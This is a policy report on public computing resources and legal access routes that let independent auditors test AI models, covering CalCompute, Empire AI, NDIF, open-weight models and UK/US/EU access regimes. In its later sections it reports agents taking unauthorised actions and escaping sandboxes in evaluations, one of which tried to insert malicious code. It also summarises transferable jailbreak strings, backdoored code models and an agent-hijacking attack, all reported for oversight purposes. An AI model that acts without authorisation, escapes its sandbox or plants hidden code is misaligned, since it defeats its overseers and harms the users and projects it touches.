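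CalCompute, the public computing cluster provided for in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is further behind. It would be housed within the University of California if possible. The Legislature wanted "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and train its users, which would give the state more independence than NAIRR has. But that part of the law takes effect only when legislators fund it, and the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says they have not yet done so.

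The law requires a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027. The state cannot appoint the consortium until the money arrives, and the consortium dissolves once it has reported. The state's register of official reports lists the deadline for the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* but shows no filing. With less than a month to go, the report is very unlikely to arrive on time. The delay may benefit auditors who want a say in CalCompute's rules, since nobody has yet decided who will be able to use CalCompute.

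New York's Empire AI has got much further, with more than $500 million in public and private funding. Its first machine, Alpha, opened in 2024 and ran at full capacity within a year, with 85 projects. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and opened in August 2026 with more than 300 projects waiting, according to the governor's office (*Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026).

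The consortium says its purpose is safe and responsible AI research for the public good. The only published breakdown of its work, in HR&A Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), sorts 139 projects by the industry they might help: 52 in technology and digital media, 47 in biotechnology and life sciences, and 40 in advanced manufacturing and clean technology. Some of the 52 may well involve testing AI, but the categories don't show which. HR&A, a consultancy, did the study for a group of Empire AI's supporters who wanted to know its economic value.

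Empire AI divides its computing time between institutions before reviewing proposals. Each institution gets 700,000 service units a year out of a total of 6.3 million, according to *Empire AI*, Columbia University's guide for its researchers. An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit, and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. A Columbia project can initially request up to 2,000 units, which would be enough for one pass of MLE-Bench on Alpha. Units cost 50 cents each and Columbia pays half, so the research group would pay $500 for all 2,000.

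This is cheap and fairly simple, but it is open only to academics at the member institutions. At Columbia, the project leader must have a full-time post that allows them to lead research. A journalist, a nonprofit auditor or a researcher in another state would have to find a New York professor willing to take on the project.

Privacy rules exclude some audits too. Empire AI is not yet certified to hold sensitive data, including information that identifies people. The university group that wanted to test an image tool on photographs of adult volunteers could not put the photographs on the machine, even if all its members worked at Columbia. The consortium expects part of Beta to meet the requirements by early 2027.

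Each EuroHPC member state allocates its own portion of the computing time, so anyone looking for audits run on the machines would have to look in many places. The UK has also joined, which gives its researchers access to some of the largest supercomputers in Europe. EuroHPC is now adding "AI Factories", which combine computers with advice and support. One of them, 1HealthAI in north-western Spain, has a budget of $97.1 million and will offer free support to companies and research centres. Its fields include genomics, farming and pharmaceuticals, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A medical AI company could get help building a diagnostic tool there, but the index does not mention a service for outsiders who want to test one.

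### How far behind the public machines are

The best long-run figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study published with the research group Epoch AI. It uses public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Companies owned less than 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and the remainder had mixed ownership.

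The leading private systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the leading public ones by 1.9, so the ratio of private to public grew by a factor of about 1.42 a year and doubled almost exactly every two years. Ownership shares show a similar trend. Public machines had 1.5 times as much computing power as private ones in 2019 and about 0.19 times as much in 2025. That is an eightfold fall in six years, which is also a halving every two years.

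The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, and because governments publicise their machines more than companies do, the public share may be smaller than it appears. The growth rates are also uncertain. Within the study's margins of error, the ratio could take anywhere from a little over one year to more than five to double. Still, companies are clearly pulling ahead. In 2019 the most powerful machine in the dataset belonged to a US government laboratory. By March 2025 the most powerful public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which belonged to the AI company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million, and the hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion.

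Since then the private machines have grown even faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with as much computing power as 760,000 Nvidia H100s, the GPU Epoch AI uses as its unit. Epoch AI projected that several sites would pass 1 million before the end of the year.

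Companies also use many sites at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the most, an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents (range 1.25 to 2.19 million). The table's figures for Empire AI and the UK's 2030 target are rough conversions from chip numbers and planned growth.

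| Computing power | Date | H100-equivalents | Compared with Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, Alpha and Beta together | August 2026 | About 850 | One-sixth |
| Isambard-AI | 2025 | About 5,400 | 1 |
| The UK's target for AIRR | 2030 | About 109,000 | 20 times |
| Meta's Prometheus | May 2026 | 760,000 | 140 times |
| OpenAI, all sites | December 2025 | 1.74 million | 320 times |

OpenAI could have supplied a full year of Isambard-AI's GPU-hours in a little over 27 hours, and the largest UK grant in under 50 minutes. About half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving users, so its research computing alone would have taken about twice as long. Governor Hochul's office calls Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the United States.

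The UK government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second). This is growth of 1.8 times a year, the same rate at which total public capacity had been growing worldwide, according to Epoch AI. If the leading private systems kept growing at 2.7 times a year, they would be 143 times larger after five years, and AIRR would have fallen behind them by a further factor of seven. The 2030 target is about the capacity xAI had at its first Colossus site in September 2024.

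Pilz and colleagues see two problems with private companies' lead in computing power. Academics who evaluate AI have to work with smaller models, because they cannot afford to rent thousands of chips. Governments also know less about what AI can do, because companies now do the leading research and publish less of it. The researchers suggest that governments could learn more by requiring companies to report how much computing power they have. That takes a law, which a country could pass without owning any GPUs.

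### Whether testers need to keep up

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a government-backed model with 519 billion parameters, on between 1,024 and 1,536 GPUs for about 73 days, according to CNAS. That is between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours. The entire lie-detection study by Goyal and colleagues took about 465 GPU-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in about five minutes.

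Buying ten more supercomputers like Isambard would not give a government's auditors any more access to a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

The reply is weaker in other cases. Some long agent tasks use billions of tokens, and a search for rare failures can take millions of runs. With an open-weight model, the auditor would have to run all of that on their own machine. Researchers may also need to retrain a model with something changed to learn why it behaves as it does. If a team wanted to repeat A.X K1's training with one suspect dataset removed, even the largest UK grant would not be enough.

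The need for testing may also grow along with the models. Suppose outside auditors needed only 5% of AIRR this year. If their needs grew 2.7 times a year, in line with the leading private systems, and AIRR grew 1.8 times a year, they would need about 36% of it after five years. No government is likely to give them that much of a machine it bought for science. There is no firm evidence that testing needs will grow this fast, but the cost of testing agents has already risen sharply.

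The way public programmes allocate computing time is currently a bigger obstacle to independent testing than the size of their machines. One per cent of Isambard-AI's capacity is about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, roughly a third of the largest grant that UKRI offers a single project. The UK could reserve that much for auditors outside government, with quick decisions and no requirement for scientific novelty, with little effect on its researchers. This would do more for independent testing than building another large machine and allocating its time by the same priorities.

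### Replacement, staff and suppliers

A public computer falls further behind newer machines each year unless it is upgraded. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers has improved by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a five-year-old chip does roughly a tenth of the work of a new one. It also uses about four times as much electricity for the same calculation. If a government promised auditors a fixed number of GPU-hours and never replaced the machine, they could do a smaller and smaller fraction of what a company could do in the same time.

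Governments have often put off replacing public research computers. In July 2025 the UK government admitted that most of its machines would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It blamed short-term funding for these "cliff-edges" and promised regular upgrades. Annual investment in the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) should pass £300 million in 2029. Worldwide, companies and other investors are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI.

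Public projects also tend to run late. In December 2025 HR&A Advisors expected Empire AI's Beta machine early in 2026 and its third machine, Gamma, in 2027. Beta was not fully running until August 2026. Governor Hochul broke ground on Gamma's building that November, and the state now expects to finish it in early 2028. Delays of this length are normal for large buildings, but the size of the largest private data centre doubles about every seven months.

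Programmes spend part of their money on the people needed to run the hardware. The UK is paying for training in research software and has chosen Edinburgh as the first of several National Supercomputing Centres, which will support users as well as run machines. Columbia holds monthly sessions on how to set up and submit a job to Empire AI. This support would save an auditor time, but the auditor would still have to hire people who can design a test and interpret the results.

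Public programmes depend heavily on a few private suppliers, most of them American. Even countries that build their own data centres to avoid American cloud companies usually use American chips. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index of 185 government-backed AI projects. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one from the United States.

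The UK has tried to spread this risk. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's chips and Dawn uses Intel's. In August 2026 the UK government added a third chip company, AMD, to its list of AIRR partners. A month earlier it had published a call for access to cloud computing, as part of its plan to combine its own machines with rented capacity. It is also looking for private partners to design, build and perhaps operate new systems.

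Researchers who rent cloud computing are easier to cut off than those whose university owns its chips. Nvidia can charge more for the next machine, and the US government could block its export, which is a real concern for a country that wants to investigate American AI companies. But neither can easily stop a test on chips that a university already owns. A cloud company can stop a test by closing the account, and the largest ones have an interest in the results. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Several of them make AI models or rent computers to the companies that do. Microsoft, for example, pledged $20 million in cloud credits to the NAIRR pilot. A researcher could use them to test a model from OpenAI, which rents computing power from Microsoft, but only while Microsoft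 kept the account open.

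## Open models on public machines

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep testing the model for years, even if a cloud company closes their account. If they have no machine of their own, they can run it on a public one. Private companies built most of the strongest downloadable models. Publicly built models are weaker, but their makers often publish the training data too, so outsiders can investigate where a model's faults came from.

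### What a researcher can do with a copy

Companies update and retire the models behind their services, so a researcher who runs a test in March may be unable to repeat it in June. Companies can also restrict access, and Tan and colleagues note that Alibaba withdrew free access to its coding tool, Qwen Code, in April 2026. A researcher with a downloaded copy can keep the same weights and settings, and the same random numbers that the program uses to pick each word. Another team can then rerun the test and get the same result, apart from small differences due to hardware. If the developer disputes a finding, both sides can examine the same file.

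A researcher with the weights can also overwrite a model's activations to test whether a pattern found by reading them causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two unfinished sentences, one about the city where the Colosseum stands and one about the Louvre. The researchers copied the activations for "Colosseum" from an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B into the same layer while the model processed the sentence about the Louvre. The model then answered "Rome" instead of "Paris". An auditor could use this technique, called activation patching, on a hiring model by swapping the activations for a man's name and a woman's to find the layers at which the swap changes the recommendation.

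Few researchers can run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, the weights would fill 6 terabytes of memory, or 75 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing the weights would reduce the memory needed, but an auditor would then be testing a slightly different model.

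Shared services spread the cost. The Public AI Inference Utility, for example, lets people use Switzerland's Apertus model for free. In May 2026, the US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory opened a service that runs open-weight and specialised scientific models for researchers (Nextgov/FCW, *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*, 2026). Its main purpose is to help scientists analyse their data faster. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by NSF and run by Northeastern University in Boston, exists specifically to let researchers look inside models.

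### How an experiment runs on NDIF

A researcher writes the experiment in Python with a free package called NNsight. Their own computer holds only an outline of the model, with the names and sizes of its parts but none of the weights. NNsight records each instruction, such as "read the output of layer 5" or "set these three values to 10", and assembles the instructions into an intervention graph instead of running the code immediately.

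Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues represent the model as a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A the set of operations and E the set of arrows connecting them. The experiment is a smaller graph, C′, with its own values V′ and operations A′. Arrows called getters carry values from the model into the experiment, from V to A′. Setters carry results back, from V′ to A. The combined graph must contain no loops. A researcher can use a value from layer 10 to change layer 20, but cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass, because the model calculates layer 10 first.

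NNsight then converts the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. A very large model is spread across many GPUs, so the first GPU passes the graph to the others. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's instructions at the points where the two graphs connect. It sends back only the values the researcher asked to keep. The changes last only for that run, so the next user gets the original model.

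Leaving the other values on the server saves a lot of time. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the outputs of all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B would total about 4 gigabytes. Downloading them would take more than a minute at 60 megabytes a second, the connection speed in one of the team's tests. An earlier system, Petals, spreads a model over volunteers' computers and has to send activations to the researcher and back each time the researcher changes them. NDIF was about as fast as Petals at running an unmodified model, but much faster at activation patching.

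The team also compared NDIF with running NNsight on a dedicated research computer. The table gives average times for loading a model and for one round of activation patching on 32 examples.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

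Each experiment is slower on NDIF because the request has to travel to the server and back. At these speeds, a researcher with a dedicated machine would make up for the loading time after about 8 experiments on the smaller model or 114 on the larger one. NDIF's main advantage is therefore that researchers don't need their own machine, but they do have to share NDIF's. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users, the typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users because the server handled their requests one at a time. An auditor who needed thousands of runs by a deadline would still want reserved time.

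### Who uses it, and on which models

NDIF's designers wanted to close the gap between the models researchers study and the best ones available. They examined 184 papers on the internals of language models, all cited in a single review. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. In 2019 and 2020 the typical newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times the size of the typical model under study, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times the size.

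Some of these researchers may have had good reasons to choose small models, which are easier to understand and cheaper to test repeatedly. The survey also ends in 2024, before many researchers could have used NDIF, so it cannot show whether the service has helped.

NDIF is now open and free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it runs on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois and accepts educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. People who cannot program can run experiments through the Workbench website. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can also ask NDIF to load other models, including versions saved partway through training.

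The largest model on NDIF's home page is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and which has less than a seventh of the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers also keep some control over who can use their models on NDIF, because a user's computer has to fetch the model's outline from Hugging Face, where the developer can restrict access. Meta could therefore keep a critic from studying Llama through NDIF, even though public money pays for the service.

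### Models that come with their training data

Most open-weight models come without their training data. The European Open Source AI Index rates models separately on their data, weights, code, documentation and licences. It also distinguishes the data behind a base model, which has only learned to continue text, from the data behind the finished product. This helps auditors because a developer may publish the base model's data but withhold the data behind the finished product.

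| Model | Builder | Parameters | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, a private Chinese company | 3 trillion | Weights |
| Apertus | Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion | Weights, training code and scripts for rebuilding the training data |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit | 32 billion | Weights, data, code and saved versions from training |
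| Prelude | OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium | 9 billion | Weights, most of the data, code, training logs and saved versions |

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 members led by Charles University in Prague, shows how much public computing power such a project can take. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers: LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. That is at least three times as many GPU-hours as South Korea's A.X K1 took to train, though the chips differ. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the project's leader, Jan Hajič, still named computing power as a significant challenge.

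The consortium has released its first official model, Prelude, which it trained on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model is broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of similar size. About 80% of the training data is English text, mathematics and code, and the rest covers more than 30 other languages. The consortium has not yet released the data for the final phase of training, which can greatly affect a model's behaviour. Prelude is only a base model, with no safety training. It never refuses a request, so researchers cannot yet use it to study how refusals fail. A version trained to follow instructions should come out within weeks.

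The training records could help an auditor find when a fault first appeared. OpenEuroLLM saved a copy of the model every 2,400 training steps, or about every 20 billion tokens. Suppose one saved version completes sentences about a minority group neutrally and the next completes them with insults. If both versions and the order of the data are available, the auditor can start with the 0.2% of the data used in training between the two. The fault might still have built up gradually from earlier text, so the search would suggest a cause without proving it.

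Retraining the model without the suspect text would be a stronger test. The standard estimate of the calculations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Prelude that is 6 × 9.1 billion × 10 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³. An Nvidia H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ calculations a second and typically achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. Retraining Prelude would therefore take roughly 380,000 GPU-hours, a little over a quarter of the largest grant on Isambard-AI. Because publicly built models are small, public machines are large enough for this kind of experiment on them.

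### What outsiders have found in published data

Some of the most useful audits of training data have examined collections shared by several developers. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. LAION-5B is a published list of more than five billion captioned web images, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used part of it. Thiel found 3,226 entries that probably pointed to such material, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the list, withdrew it and issued a cleaned version in 2024.

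Testing an image generator's outputs could show that it produces such images, but not whether it learned from photographs of real victims. Thiel could investigate that because LAION had published its list. Outsiders cannot do the same for Grok because its developer has not published the training images.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a collection of web text that Google created to train a language model. To remove offensive pages, Google deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist. The researchers found that this filter removed about 42% of the documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English. An auditor who saw only the finished model might notice that it handled African American English badly, but would have to guess why. The researchers also found questions from standard AI tests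 in the data, which can inflate a model's scores.

Such a search takes storage and processing power, because 10 trillion tokens of text fill roughly 40 terabytes. OpenEuroLLM has put the datasets in its catalogue on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum, where other users can read them without making their own copies. An auditor with an account could start searching straight away. However, publishing data can expose personal information or infringe copyright, and anyone with the original LAION-5B had a list of links to illegal images.

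### How far open models trail closed ones

Auditors who can study only open models need to know how closely these resemble the closed models that most people use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

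On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to ability on unfamiliar tasks. These figures compare only released models, and companies often have stronger ones in-house.

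The three-month figure is weak evidence about public AI, because Moonshot and Amazon are private companies. Kimi has more than 300 times as many parameters as Prelude and about 43 times as many as Apertus. Tan and colleagues, most of whom work on open or public AI projects, call the quality of OpenEuroLLM's early models "unremarkable" beside families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. They also say that Europe spread its public computing power over too many national models for any to reach the frontier. A public body that wants to study a nearly up-to-date model therefore has to use a private company's weights, usually without the training data. If it also wants the data, it has to accept a much weaker model.

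### Which findings carry over to closed models

Methods are the part of open-model research that transfers best to closed models. Researchers can develop a way of reading activations on Llama and later use it on a closed model if the developer gives them access. Anthropic already had an internal tool, Garçon, that let its staff inspect and modify large models, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt NDIF's approach for outsiders.

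A failure in an open model can also show outsiders what to look for in a closed one. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes how researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used public computing time to show that an attacker could manipulate code-writing AI models into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. Customers of commercial coding assistants therefore have good reason to ask how the developers check for tampering, although the finding does not prove that any of these products has been tampered with.

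The best-known evidence on whether attacks on open models transfer to closed ones comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues. They used the gradients of small open-weight models to find apparently meaningless strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests, then added the same strings to requests sent to closed models. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and about half the time on GPT-4, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. One possible reason is that the open models were trained partly on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled OpenAI's models more closely. An attack developed on an open model can therefore expose a serious weakness in a closed one, but auditors have to test it on the closed model to know whether it does.

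Exact rates measured on one model are a poor guide to another, even when both are open. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on replies alone worked much better on Gemma than on Mistral. A closed service adds further differences, such as hidden instructions, safety filters and tools. If Llama gives dangerous advice in 3% of tests, researchers cannot use that figure as an estimate for ChatGPT.

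Reassuring results from open-weight models are less likely to hold for closed models than alarming ones. If an open model can carry out a dangerous task, the best closed models probably can too, at least with their safeguards off, because they are usually more capable. But if the open model fails, a closed model several months ahead might still succeed. Closed models may also learn in ways that open ones do not. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead in one area by training directly on user feedback, which would give outsiders even less reason to assume that open and closed models fail in the same ways.

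A finding about training data applies to a closed model only if that model was trained on the same data. Meta disclosed that it had used C4 to train its first Llama model, so the bias in C4's filter was relevant to that model too. Most developers of closed models no longer disclose such details, so a regulator would have to require them to say whether they had used a dataset with a known fault.

### The risk of releasing weights

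Open weights help criminals as well as auditors. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals and run it where no company can monitor its use, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that people could also misuse their tools for looking inside models to find weaknesses to exploit.

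The risk a new release adds depends on what is already available. A criminal who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro has little use for Prelude, so publishing Prelude probably adds very little risk. The same would be true of Apertus and OLMo for most purposes, though a small model trained on specialised data, such as data about viruses, could be dangerous despite scoring low on general benchmarks. If a government built a model as capable as the best closed ones, publishing its weights could give many people abilities they could otherwise get only with a company's safeguards in place.

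For a model like that, a public body could keep the weights on its own servers and let approved researchers send in experiments, as NDIF does. The researchers could still change activations and repeat one another's tests on a fixed version. The public body could record what they did and block anyone who tried to extract the weights or develop an attack, but it could also block a researcher whose results embarrassed the government. One safeguard would be to give a second institution, such as a university in another country, its own copy and the right to decide who uses that copy.

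## Public evaluators' access to private models: voluntary agreements and legal powers

The weights of most leading AI models are stored on machines that the developer owns or rents. A public body that wants to test one of these models needs the developer's permission or a law that requires the developer to give it access. More computing power does not remove that need. The UK's AISI has guaranteed time on public supercomputers, but in September 2026 Anthropic reportedly released Claude Mythos 5.1, from a line of models known for their hacking ability, without letting the institute test it first.

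The UK relies on voluntary agreements with companies for public evaluators' access to private models. The United States has such agreements too, along with a federal review process whose terms are secret. The EU can order a company to give evaluators access to its model.

| Route | Who tests | If the company refuses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK agreements | AISI | AISI has no legal remedy | In use, with at least one reported gap |
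| US agreements and federal review | CAISI, the National Security Agency and other agencies | No penalty in the published rules | Agreements in use; terms of the review unpublished |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office, or experts the European Commission appoints | Fines and, in extreme cases, removal from the market | In force since August; no known order for access |

### What AISI learns when companies cooperate

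Companies enter AISI's agreements voluntarily, so each one chooses which models to offer, how early, and how much to reveal about how they work. Some have given AISI extensive access. In 2025, for example, OpenAI let it attack the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the testers had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. They submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and retraining its filters. A customer might have found a few of the same weaknesses, but could not have seen which safeguard had failed.

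AISI has also published findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. In August its testers caught agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives a rate of 21%. In one of those cases the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. With only 43 tests, the true rate in scenarios like these could be from about 10% to 36%. Safety testers also tend to choose situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often the model would act this way in everyday use.

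Companies get free expert testing from these arrangements, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the product. AISI's computers and staff give companies a reason to let it in. Miles Brundage, lead author of the AI Assurance Levels proposal, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. But a company that no longer wants the help can stop accepting it.

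### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Days later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper described this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute until after release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) made the narrower claim that it was a first for Anthropic. The Next Web repeated the report without independently verifying it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still works closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week.

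Anthropic gave no public reason for the decision and did not answer Kelly's publication, ITPro, when it asked for comment.

UK officials suspect that Anthropic left AISI out because American AI companies are turning protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration, a fear they described to the Financial Times. The published accounts contain no evidence that anyone in Washington asked Anthropic to do this, and the other evidence is mixed. In June the US government had imposed export restrictions on two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users for a time. Anthropic would have had that in mind when it planned its next launch. But OpenAI had just given AISI its newest model, and in the same week as the Financial Times report the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks. Both facts are hard to reconcile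 with a general ban on sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on only the newest and most dangerous models would fit better, but so would a private commercial decision or a lack of time.

AISI had no obvious way around the refusal. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it formed around the original Mythos model. An evaluator that is not a partner therefore can't buy an account and run black-box tests, as it could with a product on general sale.

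Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more of this. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would give AISI some leverage, but only over companies that wanted to sell in Britain. A developer that releases a model only to selected partners could exclude British ones.

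The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether the company had made an exception or changed its policy. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that, in the company's own controlled tests, the model was less likely to break out of closed test environments. It is unclear whether AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release. AISI would have been well placed to check Anthropic's result, because its August findings were about unauthorised behaviour by agents.

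### CAISI's agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

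These tests have also been useful. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an outsider control the computer session the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

CAISI's position is insecure because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it and no law requires it to exist. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would protect CAISI from a future secretary who wanted to close it, but without a power to demand models, the centre would still depend on companies to offer them.

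### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Trump administration officials had strongly opposed oversight (Fortune, 2026) until Anthropic's announcement of the first Mythos model in April changed the administration's attitude. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

The first is a classified test of how good a model is at hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop it. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

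The second is a voluntary framework for the companies that make such models. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. The government could therefore see a model well before the public did. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or clearance, and it contains no penalty for a company that stays out.

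CAISI has only a small part in this. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the NSA makes the decision. deBlanc-Knowles, in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, points out that hacking tests were originally part of CAISI's job, and warns that companies may not know which agency to deal with. A company could also give two agencies the same model on different terms. The NSA has long experience of hacking, but it is secretive and the tests are classified, so outsiders are unlikely to learn how a model did. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies.

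The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a letter in which groups from the left and the right asked the administration to publish it. By mid-October, they still did not know such basic facts as which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last of these matters to AISI because such a rule might explain the Mythos 5.1 decision. If the framework contains no such rule, the officials' suspicion is somewhat less plausible.

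Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer who knew the tests of a model's hacking ability could train the model to pass or fail them. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would keep those tests classified but make public a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the government was reviewing their models.

### Whether "voluntary" means voluntary

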